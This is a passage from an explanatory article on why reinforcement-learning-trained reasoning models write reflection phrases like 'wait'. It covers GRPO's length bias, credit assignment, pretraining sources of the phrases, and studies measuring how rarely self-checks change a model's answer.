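| Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B | Low rates of verification and enumeration | About 3–4 times higher |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking near 0% | About 50% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Low rates | No noticeable growth |

Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence for DeepSeek's side. The base model hardly ever attempted a correction, and not just because it failed to answer, since it could already solve 43.6% of the 500 MATH test questions. After training, its average score across six benchmarks rose from 27.6% to 49.6%. In one response, the trained model makes a real correction. It substitutes its solution back into the original expression, finds that the solution fails, writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer.

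Zeng and colleagues describe this as reflection emerging "from scratch", but a near-zero rate before training may still be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. Each training step used 1,024 questions with eight responses each, so a behavior that appeared in one response out of a thousand would turn up about eight times per step. GRPO could then reinforce it whenever the answer was right. They also instructed GPT-4o to look actively for beneficial behaviors, which may have inflated the counts. But they used the same instructions before and after training, so this can't easily explain a jump of this size.

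For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with a count of seven markers, including "wait", "recheck" and "however". The markers stayed rare throughout training while the labelled behaviors rose sharply. Reading the responses, the researchers found many checks that used none of the words, such as recalculating a dot product before relying on it. A base model can also write "recheck" without checking anything, so the search for phrases at epoch 0 gives only a rough idea of what a base model can do.

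### Where the phrases come from

The obvious source of these phrases is the text that base models train on. Yeo and colleagues looked for them in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that developers often use in pretraining. They had GPT-4o list phrases typical of an aha moment, then searched the collection using MinHash, a fast method for finding similar passages. Many matches came from discussion forums, where people propose approaches, point out each other's errors and try again. They suggest that long reasoning traces may originate in human conversation, but add that forums make up a lot of OpenWebMath, so a search would find many matches there anyway.

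Gandhi and colleagues had a Qwen model classify 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, a similar collection, and found that verification and backtracking were uncommon in ordinary mathematical writing. Textbooks and papers usually present the finished argument without the false starts. This finding is consistent with the forum result, because a small share of a very large collection can contain many examples.

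They then tested whether changing the training text would change the model. They assembled one set of OpenWebMath documents with the four behaviors and another with almost none, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both as questions followed by reasoning and an answer. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards. They trained Llama-3.2-3B further on each set separately, then used reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after training on the behavior-rich set, but improved only a little after training on the other. Since Qwen had rewritten both sets, its style can't explain the difference. This is stronger evidence for the pretraining explanation than the forum search, because the researchers changed the training text and observed the effect.

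Some of the text may have come from other language models. Zeng and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5's reflective behavior to the large amount of model-generated text in its pretraining data. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining included chat-model data. They suspect it was trained on questions joined to their answers, which would explain why it does best without a template. If so, Qwen2.5-Math is a base model only in a loose sense, and it may write "recheck" partly because it is imitating an earlier model.

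*DeepSeek-R1* states that DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic data when pretraining V3-Base. The OpenAI models' answers in its web data may not have contained much open self-correction, because o1's raw reasoning was never public and ordinary chatbot answers tend to be polished. "\*awkward silence\*" also reads more like a person joking online than like a chatbot. DeepSeek hasn't published the pretraining data, so outsiders can't count how many of the relevant passages people wrote. That count would affect how much credit human writing deserves relative to earlier models. The phrases would still predate R1-Zero, because V3-Base trained on all of this text before reinforcement learning began.

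Researchers have a better chance of tracing the source in OLMo-2, because its developers have published its training data as well as its checkpoints. Essential AI's researchers were surprised to find so much explicit reflection in models trained mainly on ordinary web text, and they list finding the data responsible as a next step.

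## Why do these phrases multiply during training?

Base models already write reflection markers, but some write far more of them after reinforcement learning. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared it with the original on 120 AIME problems. The average number of "Wait"s per response rose from 0.3 to 5.7. Responses also doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504, but "Wait" still became nine or ten times as frequent, rising from about 0.09 to 0.88 per thousand tokens. DeepSeek's raw totals, by contrast, don't show whether the words became more frequent or the responses only became longer.

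An outcome reward could cause this in at least three ways:

- Useful retries: the re-checking that the phrase announces leads to more right answers, so training reinforces it.
- Accidental association: the phrase tends to appear in right answers without helping to produce them.
- Optimizer bias: the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model favors longer responses, whatever they contain.

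All three can operate in the same training run, and a rising count of "wait" looks the same under each.

### One score for every token

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a response deserve credit for its result. An outcome reward leaves this problem unsolved. GRPO's comparison of each response with the group's average gives a number called the advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

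R_i is the reward for response i, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response gets the same advantage.

Suppose a model answers a question four times and scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If "wait" occurs once in each right answer and once in one of the wrong ones, its net push is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, before an adjustment for length that comes up below. The push is +1 if the word led the model to correct an error, and it is also +1 if the model had already finished and then repeated the same algebra. (Adding the pushes together is a simplification. Training changes the probability of "wait" after a particular stretch of text, and the change carries over only partly to other places.)

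But an idle phrase can keep becoming more common only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if a word is equally likely to appear in right and wrong answers, the upward and downward pushes on it cancel on average. It may gain by luck in one group of four, but over thousands of groups it will lose about as often as it gains.

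A phrase could easily be associated with correct answers without causing them. If every correct answer in a set of problems is a whole number, a model might write "let me double-check" mostly after reaching a whole number. The phrase would then result from being on the right track. Differences in difficulty between questions distort comparisons of finished responses, but they can't create this association during training because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same question.

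Shared credit also causes a failure at the last step to suppress the correct reasoning before it, according to *R³L* (2026), which proposes a new training method. This can happen when the model re-checks a right answer and changes it to a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a research team at Alibaba, found such cases while training Qwen2.5-32B and named them "Oops moments". In one, the model had a correct result, wrote "Wait, let me double check", introduced a constraint about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" and gave a wrong answer. The reward of 0 discourages the correct derivation as much as the harmful check.

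Some newer methods try to divide the credit more precisely. *R³L* compares two attempts that share an opening and updates the model only on the part where they differ. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about images, gives more of the positive credit to tokens that depend on both the image and the question. It does this because equal credit would also reinforce the generic templates and formatting phrases in a successful response.

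*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* shows that how training assigns credit to tokens can affect how often a model changes approach. Yeo and colleagues trained a Llama model with PPO and varied the discount factor, which reduces the credit for tokens far from the end of the response. With a factor of 0.99, a token 500 places before the end would get less than 1% of full credit. When they lowered the factor, the model switched approaches more often, quickly giving up on any that did not soon lead to an answer, and its accuracy fell. They suspect that the early steps toward a solution were getting too little credit. They measured switching by counting how often the model wrote "alternatively", so a training setting can make such a phrase more common while making the model less accurate.

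### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO doesn't apply the advantages directly. It maximizes this quantity, averaged over many questions:

J = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_i,t A_i , clip(ρ_i,t , 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

- G is the number of responses to the question.
- |o_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and t runs over those tokens.
- ρ_i,t is the probability that the current model gives to token t, divided by the probability it had when the model wrote the response.
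- ε is a small number. The clip function removes the incentive to move ρ further once it has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favors.

The original method also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which many R1-Zero replications leave out.

The length bias comes from the factor 1/|o_i|, which divides each answer's advantage by its length in tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, it favors the short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger reward.

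Dividing by length can also push up a phrase that has no association with success. Suppose "wait" appears once in each of the four responses from the earlier example. Without the division, its pushes add up to zero. If the right answers are 500 tokens long and the wrong ones 2,000, dividing by length changes the sum to 2/500 − 2/2,000, or +0.003. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so their penalties are diluted more.

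Liu and colleagues identified the length bias in their March paper, along with a second bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If one response in sixteen is right, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by about 4. If half are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages only double. Questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong therefore get extra weight. On very hard questions, this favors the rare correct response and whatever phrases it contains.

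Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. It uses R_i − mean(R) as the advantage and divides every response by the same constant, such as the maximum length allowed. A token in a wrong answer then gets the same penalty whether the answer is 100 tokens long or 1,000.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, response length rose along with reward under both. When the improvement in reward slowed, GRPO's responses kept getting longer, while the length of Dr. GRPO's stayed under control. On the test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, with no loss of accuracy. A Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. So GRPO's formula caused part of the growth that people had taken for longer thinking. But because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions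 at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

The same problem appears in PPO code. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five popular open-source implementations they checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

The length bias probably wasn't the only thing making R1-Zero's right answers longer. Its right and wrong responses to Liu and colleagues' MATH questions were both about eight times as long as DeepSeek-V3-Base's, although dividing by length should favor short right answers. Some of the increase may have come from training that lengthened wrong answers, since a model can't predict which kind it is writing, and some from R1-Zero solving harder questions that need more working.

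### A dispute about the mechanism

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree that wrong answers drive length up, but they dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation. A longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so the two wrong answers above each receive a total penalty of 1. They attribute the growth instead to how training affects the token that ends a response. Training on a right answer makes that token more likely, while training on a wrong answer makes every token in it less likely, including the last, so the model tends to write for longer next time.

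They derive a more specific result for PPO, which usually passes the final reward backwards with a decay of 0.95 per token, so only the last few dozen tokens receive much of it. The penalty for a wrong answer then shrinks in proportion to length when averaged over the whole response, so a longer wrong answer has a lower loss (the quantity that training minimizes).

They tested this on a small model distilled from R1, using only four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received the same reward of −0.5. Its responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they lengthened. This is good evidence that length can increase without useful reflection contributing to it, at least in a model that already writes long traces. GRPO would not have created this pressure toward longer responses on the same four problems, because when all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages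 are zero.

The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Liu and colleagues calculate the penalty per token, which does fall with length. Fatemi and colleagues' argument about the stopping token applies whether or not the formula divides by length, so it could account for some of the early growth that remained under Dr. GRPO. Their argument might also explain why the phrases become more frequent as responses get longer, though this is conjecture. A model that becomes less likely to stop after giving an answer has to write something next, and "wait, let me check" is a natural way to continue.

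Other training runs show that results depend heavily on the starting model. Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long traces from another reasoning model, then trained them with PPO and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Responses grew until they hit the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell because many were cut off. They used OpenRLHF, one of the five implementations on Liu and colleagues' list, so the length bias may have contributed.

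When the researchers applied PPO directly to the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run in which "recheck" became no more frequent, response length fell and then recovered without exceeding its starting level. During the recovery, the model's output also became more like the base model's. The researchers suspect that a penalty for departing from the base model caused the length to rise again. An increase in length midway through training can therefore reflect a return to the base model's behavior.

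Longer responses can be more accurate, but training can lengthen them past the point where the added text helps. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length on mathematics and code, and finds that accuracy rises with length up to an intermediate point and then falls.

### Learning the format, then retrying

The clearest case of useful retries comes from Countdown. In their February pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen-2.5-3B on the game with GRPO and used three reward levels:

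- 0 if the program could not find an answer in the required format
- 0.1 if the format was right but the answer was wrong
- 1 if both were right

Response length fell at first and then surged. The rewards explain this more simply than the aha moment to which other replications had attributed it. Until step 88, the model was mainly learning to earn the 0.1 reward for format, which required only finishing within the token limit and putting its answer between the right tags. This made long, wrong responses rarer and lowered the average length. After step 88, the model started earning the full reward more often by making more attempts at each problem, which made its correct responses longer and raised the average.

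GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps explain why such a small reward could dominate. If four responses score 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if the rewards had been 1, 1, 0 and 0. So while nearly every answer is wrong, format counts as much as correctness would. Once the model finds a right answer, scores of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give advantages of about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others, so training now discourages well-formatted wrong answers.

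The rise in reward fits Liu and colleagues' view that training turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. But reward could also rise because the model made more attempts, each no better than before. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success and the model recognizes the target when it reaches it, five attempts succeed about 23% of the time and twenty succeed about 64% of the time. Retrying therefore helps whether or not reflection improves. To show that reflection itself had improved, Liu and colleagues would have needed to compare how often a single retry succeeded early and late in training. They also report that superficial reflection increased after step 88, as a side effect, and added to the response length.

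Their other experiment suggests that response length is a poor measure of reflection. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 8,000 MATH problems, and response length fell for roughly 1,700 gradient steps (individual updates to the model) before it began to rise. The total number of reflection markers did not fall and rise with it. This result is preliminary because the run was still in progress when they published and their list of markers left out "wait".

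Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown experiments give better evidence that training favors useful behaviors. When they primed Llama with examples of four behaviors, reinforcement learning increased verification and backtracking but reduced subgoal setting and working backwards. If training amplified whatever was present in successful responses, all four should have grown. But when they primed the model with backtracking and only one of the declining behaviors, that behavior persisted. It may have been useful when there were fewer alternatives, or it may have persisted through an accidental association with backtracking. Later in training, Qwen kept trying combinations after it had dropped most of its verbal checks, which supports the distinction between retries and phrases.

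*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) more cleanly separates a pattern's usefulness from its frequency. It uses an invented arithmetic task in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems the model applies a series of steps to a starting number, and in others it works out the starting number from the result. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on two methods, one working forward through the steps and the other backward, and then trained it on longer problems using GRPO with an outcome reward.

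Models that had learned only one method leveled off at about 50% or 60%, while models that had learned both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which method suited which problem. When 75% or 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the share of forward reasoning in the responses rose to match.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that the growth of backtracking and aha moments may have the same cause. If so, "wait" becomes common because checking suits many of the training problems, even if the checks don't improve. Researchers could test this by changing the mix of problems, which should change how often the phrases appear. However, the two arithmetic methods are complete ways of solving a problem, while a phrase such as "wait" can spread without any method behind it.

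### Why "wait" changes more than the algebra

Even when every token in a response shares the same advantage, training changes "wait" much more than, say, a plus sign, because the size of the change also depends on how likely the token already was. A model assigns each possible next token a score and converts the scores to probabilities. When training reinforces a token that had probability p, the push on its score is proportional to 1 − p. The push is therefore 90 times as large for a "wait" that had a 10% chance (0.9) as for a plus sign that had a 99% chance (0.01).

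Researchers measure this uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token is almost certain and higher when several are plausible. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculated it for more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.672, which is roughly the uncertainty of a 60–40 choice between two tokens. Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The paper calls them forking tokens, because the reasoning can go in different directions from there.

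The researchers then trained base models using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with ordinary training, and a 32-billion-parameter model did better, by 7.71 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 11.04 on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% made performance much worse. So nearly all of the useful learning happens at points where the model is uncertain, and words like "wait" often appear there. The experiment did not isolate the effect of "wait", because it treated all high-entropy tokens alike.

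Training also leaves the model uncertain at mostly the same points. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that the 20% of positions with the highest entropy overlapped by more than 86% before and after training. Outcome rewards mostly promote tokens that the base model already ranked highly. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot team, examines the points where training made a real difference. In Qwen2.5-32B, the trained model's top token at those points was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under one training method and more than 90% under another.

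These few changes have a large effect on accuracy. The Qwen Pilot team let the base model write AIME 2024 solutions but took a token from one of the trained models wherever the two disagreed strongly. Swapping in about 38 tokens per response raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Conversely, putting about 29 base-model tokens into each of the trained model's responses eliminated the gain.

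Few of the important tokens are reflection markers. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their Qwen3-4B models, using the trained model's choice wherever its most likely token differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. They then examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all sixteen attempts. Of 9,099 changes to the text, 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.1% involved opening or pause words such as "Alright" and "Wait". Some of the pauses came at sensible moments. In one response, the trained model added 404 and 405 to get 809, then wrote "Wait" and checked for double-counting, where the base model would have moved on.

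A small share of the changes can still have a large effect. The trained model began its responses with "Alright, I have this problem", which contains no mathematics but seems to be more than an accidental association. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with "Alright" and let it continue freely, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the gain from training. The opening probably leads the model to continue in the style of someone working through a problem, and that style seems to produce more right answers. Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy, so the effect of a reflective word seems to depend more on where it appears.

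## How often does reflection change the answer?

Reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have written it down. In October 2025, *First Try Matters* reported on the answers that eight models wrote inside their reasoning traces. More than 90% of the re-checks between one answer and the next left the answer unchanged, and for most models less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures don't include corrections that a model makes before it first writes down an answer.

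### Following the answers through a trace

A trace often contains several candidate answers before the final one. To find them, the researchers numbered the lines of each trace and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, list every line that answers the question or is one trivial step from doing so. If the question asks for the last three digits of N, a line that gives N = 7,000,456 yields the candidate answer 456. A line that still needs real algebra doesn't count. This means gpt-oss-120b only has to recognize what the question asks for and doesn't need to solve the problem.

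The researchers count all the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection, whether or not it contains a marker such as "wait". A program then marks each candidate right or wrong, which gives five kinds of transition.

| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Kind of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
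| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

The eight models range from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four learned to reason through reinforcement learning and four through distillation. Each model generated 3,427 responses to questions from five mathematics benchmarks: 32 attempts at each of the 60 questions from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, four attempts at each of 83 questions from the easier AMC competition, and one attempt at each of 675 problems from Olympiad Bench and 500 from MATH500, the standard MATH test set.

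Four people checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted about 94% of them. Most candidates were therefore genuine, but this check doesn't measure how many the extractor missed.

### From rare corrections to accuracy

The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens. It raised average accuracy across the five benchmarks by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

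The share of corrective transitions understates how often models correct themselves. If a trace contains the candidate answers 12, 12, 15 and 15, and the right answer is 15, the model has corrected itself, but two of its three transitions are confirmatory. The extractor also records every restatement, so a model that repeats its answer on the next line adds a confirmatory "reflection" without checking anything. With five candidates per response, and therefore four transitions, a corrective share of 2% would mean about eight corrections per hundred responses.

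Comparing the first candidate with the final answer avoids this problem, but the possible gain depends on how many first answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1, got 89.1% of its first answers right on average. Correcting every wrong answer could have added 10.9 points, but the actual gain was about 1.5.

*REIN* (2026), which combines reflection on a draft answer with the option to abstain, reports that reflection repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). That is a net gain of 60 right answers out of 3,201, or 1.9 percentage points. A small overall gain can therefore come from a check that repairs one error in nine and does little damage.

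### What the gain means on hard problems

Results differ widely between benchmarks, which an overall average hides. The table below shows the average results for the eight models in *First Try Matters* on each benchmark. The last column gives the gain as a share of the wrong first answers. Because of rounding, some gains don't exactly match the difference between the columns.

| Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain (points) | Share of errors repaired, net |
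|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.8% | 0.6 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 2.1 | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2% | 75.1% | 6.0 | 19% |
| MATH500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 | 42% |

On MATH500, the easiest of the five benchmarks, final answers are wrong far less often than first answers. On AIME, where rechecking would seem most useful, models almost never correct a wrong first answer. With 960 responses per model, a gain of 0.6 percentage points is about six responses.

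Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern, since Olympiad Bench and AIME 2024 are about equally hard for these models but the gain is ten times as large on Olympiad Bench. The form of the answers may matter. AIME answers are always whole numbers, while answers in Olympiad Bench and MATH500 can be formulas, intervals or lists of solutions. Automatic marking may reject a first candidate that is incomplete or badly written, and the model may then "correct" it just by writing it out properly.

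The researchers' early-stopping experiment gives some support to this explanation. They trained a small model to detect candidate answers, used it to stop Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one, and had Qwen3-8B write its final answer from there.

| Benchmark | Gain from first candidate to final answer | Accuracy lost by stopping at first candidate |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
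| AMC | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| MATH500 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

If the later text had been correcting the mathematics, stopping early should have lowered accuracy by about as much as the later text had raised it. On Olympiad Bench and MATH500 accuracy fell much less than that, which would fit a model that only needed to write out its first answer properly. The detector may also have missed some first candidate answers and let the model continue. On AIME accuracy fell by more than the later text had raised it, probably because the detector sometimes flagged an intermediate result as an answer and cut off reasoning that was still needed.

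Stopping at the first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The researchers then added a classifier that reads the question and predicts whether further reflection is likely to help. If so, the model could continue to its third candidate. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, which raised the share of wrong answers by nearly a fifth, from 15.3% to 18.2%. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell by 5.0 points. A milder setting saved 12.0% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy by one point.

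A gain of one to three points from reflection could justify the extra computation for someone who needs as many right answers as possible, but might not for someone answering millions of routine questions. The gain is weak evidence that models can correct a failed attempt at a hard problem by reviewing it.

### What the checks contain

Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 made only five corrections after giving an answer, all to formatting. In the same analysis, QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three right ones to wrong. In most checks, both models repeated their earlier reasoning and seldom considered what might have caused an error, which helps explain why the checks changed so little.

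The researchers then took 62 cases where one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the trace off after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, with examples of how to do so. The models corrected 43 of the 62, so they could often find a right answer that their own checks had missed. However, as in Essential AI's test with planted errors, every case began with a wrong answer, so the test couldn't show whether the same prompt would also spoil right ones. The researchers also didn't test how often the models would succeed if they simply tried again.

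In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, researchers from Zhejiang University and Alibaba define a self-affirmation reflection as one that only affirms what came before, usually after a correct step. They studied solutions to 500 MATH problems from a small model distilled from R1, and used a language model to label the reflections. Its labels were 80.6% accurate on 20 problems that the researchers had labelled by hand. It had most trouble with affirmations that just repeat a conclusion, without a phrase such as "that's correct".

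The distilled model tended to give the first word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection only affirmed earlier work. When the researchers resampled from the start of these reflections, the model sometimes skipped the check and continued the solution. Blocking "wait" wherever its probability was low shortened five models' responses by 8.4% to 18.7% and changed average accuracy by less than one point. However, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for four of the five models.

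A model can also affirm a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to count the ways to arrange 3 mathematics books and 5 English books on a shelf with each subject kept together. It calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320 and adds "Yes, that's correct". But the two blocks can only go in two orders, so the right answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440.

Models also write many of these checks on problems that hardly need them. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) finds that reflective steps often make up about a third or more of all steps, and that the share was highest on MATH500 for every model tested. *First Try Matters* also finds that models reflect more on easier problems. Magistral-Small, for example, averaged 9.32 candidate answers per response on MATH500 but 3.85 on the harder AIME 2024.

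Reflection takes up a larger share of the trace on easy problems, mainly because the model reaches its first answer sooner. In absolute terms, all eight models wrote fewer tokens after their first candidate answer on the easier MATH500 than on either AIME. Magistral-Small wrote 5,936 on MATH500, compared with about 6,400 on each AIME. Still, 5,936 tokens is a lot when 94% of the first answers are already right.

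### When a check spoils a right answer

Qwen Pilot says "Oops moments", where a re-check replaces a right answer with a wrong one, are common. In one of the team's examples, the model reaches the correct answer, 11, then writes "However, re-examining the problem" and changes its answer to 17. The evidence comes from a large evaluation of the team's training run.

Other counts suggest that finished models seldom change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *REIN*, this happened to 0.9% of correct drafts. *First Try Matters* compared final answers with first candidates across 40 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. The final answers were more accurate in 35 and less accurate in three. These comparisons show only the net change, so models may have spoiled some correct answers even where accuracy rose.

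Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are much more critical of reflection in *FoE*. The title is short for "Forest of Errors", their image of one early mistake branching into others. They compare the first full solution in a trace with later ones and conclude that the first is the best. They warn that later solutions may lead a model away from a right answer in up to 21.2% of cases.

That percentage leaves out every case where a right answer stayed right, which is probably the most common outcome on most benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they report that 15.5% of the remaining cases went from right to wrong, 79.1% stayed wrong and 5.4% went from wrong to right. The model's overall accuracy in their tests was 61.1%. If these figures describe the same responses, later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one in about 6% of all responses and corrected a wrong answer in about 2%.

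On those figures, removing the later solutions should raise accuracy by about four points. In an appendix, the researchers test a close version of this by stopping the model once its answer stabilizes. Accuracy on AIME 2025 went from 61.1% to 61.3%. Across seven models and five benchmarks, early stopping alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Their full method does improve accuracy, but it also changes how the model writes its first solution.

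*First Try Matters* found a gain of 2.9 points from later reflection for the same model and benchmark, though with different settings and higher overall accuracy. Overall, the evidence suggests that later solutions have little net effect on accuracy, with a small benefit in some tests.

*First Try Matters* stopped the model as soon as an answer appeared and lost accuracy. Jiang and colleagues instead paused the model at regular intervals and asked for its answer using four prompts, with 12 samples for each. They stopped it only when the most common answer was the same for all four prompts and made up at least 60% of the samples for each. This cut the tokens Qwen3-8B used on AIME 2025 by 45% without lowering accuracy. Further reasoning therefore seems to help mainly while the model's answer is unsettled, and the answer can still be unsettled after the model first writes it down.

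### Corrections before the first answer

On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,705 after it. If it fixed a sign error 3,000 tokens into a response, *First Try Matters* would count the fix as part of reaching a right first answer. So on the hardest problems, the method leaves out most of the text where a correction could occur.

Chen and colleagues give an example of the kind of correction that comparing candidate answers could miss. In a geometry problem, part of a triangle has an area of 288, but the model calculates 81 for the whole triangle. It identifies the contradiction, traces it to coordinates meant only for drawing the figure, and starts again. This area is an intermediate result, so there is no wrong candidate answer to compare with a later right one. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of diagnosis as successful but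 uncommon.

Models seem to correct themselves more readily during the first solution than during later ones. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts pointing out errors from the first fifth of a trace. Qwen3-8B made a real correction 67.1% of the time when the prompt came during the first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later solutions. In most of the remaining cases, it either refused to make a correction or reworded the text and continued with the same faulty logic. However, the later prompts came further from the original error, and by then the model had usually given an answer based on it. The difference may therefore reflect distance or commitment to an answer as well as a weaker ability to correct.

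Their error counts support the same conclusion. Qwen3-8B's first solutions on AIME 2025 averaged nearly 50 errors, in 6.9 separate error trees of about 7 errors each, yet 61.1% of its final answers were right. If the labels are even roughly accurate, the model must often correct its mistakes or find a way around them before it reaches an answer.

Reinforcement learning may increase checking both before and after a model reaches the answer. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) applied R1-Zero-like training to Qwen3-4B-Base and found that checking words increased both before and after the first sentence containing the verified answer. The paper interprets the increase before that sentence as consistent with useful checking and the increase after it as a sign of overthinking.

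*First Try Matters* also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 in the 32-billion-parameter one, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The paper concludes that training mainly improves the first attempt. The numbers fit that conclusion, but part of the improvement could come from better checking before the first answer. Both models had already learned from long reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a base model.

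### Can a check help without changing anything?

Checking an answer can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer, if the check would have caught an error. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right, and a check never rejects a right answer but catches half of the wrong ones. It will confirm 90 answers, of which 80, or 89%, are right. A confirmed answer is then more reliable than an unchecked one, which is right 80% of the time, even though most of the checks changed nothing.

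The benefit is small if the check catches few errors. If it catches only 11% of them, the repair rate in *REIN*, about 82% of the confirmed answers will be right, barely better than the original 80%. The large number of confirmations in *First Try Matters* therefore doesn't show whether the checks are useful. The share of wrong answers they leave uncorrected is better evidence, and on AIME they leave nearly all of them uncorrected.

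Confirmatory reflection may also be useful as training material. The researchers collected correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets, called cut-at-1 to cut-at-6, by cutting the traces at the first through sixth candidate answers and having the original model write a final answer from there. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with more reflection covered fewer questions, from 6,754 in cut-at-1 down to 3,405 in cut-at-6.

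They used these sets to fine-tune a Llama model and a Qwen model that had not been trained to reason at length. With traces from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher for cut-at-6 than for cut-at-1. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and later reflection for only 0.3, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, later reflection accounted for a much larger share of the gain, 1.15 of 3.8 points, and better first answers accounted for the other 2.65.

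The researchers suggest that repeated checks expose the model to several ways of solving the same problem. This could explain why training on these checks helps a model even when they didn't change the answer in the original trace. The models may instead have learned to check more before giving a first answer, though the text before that answer stayed about the same length.

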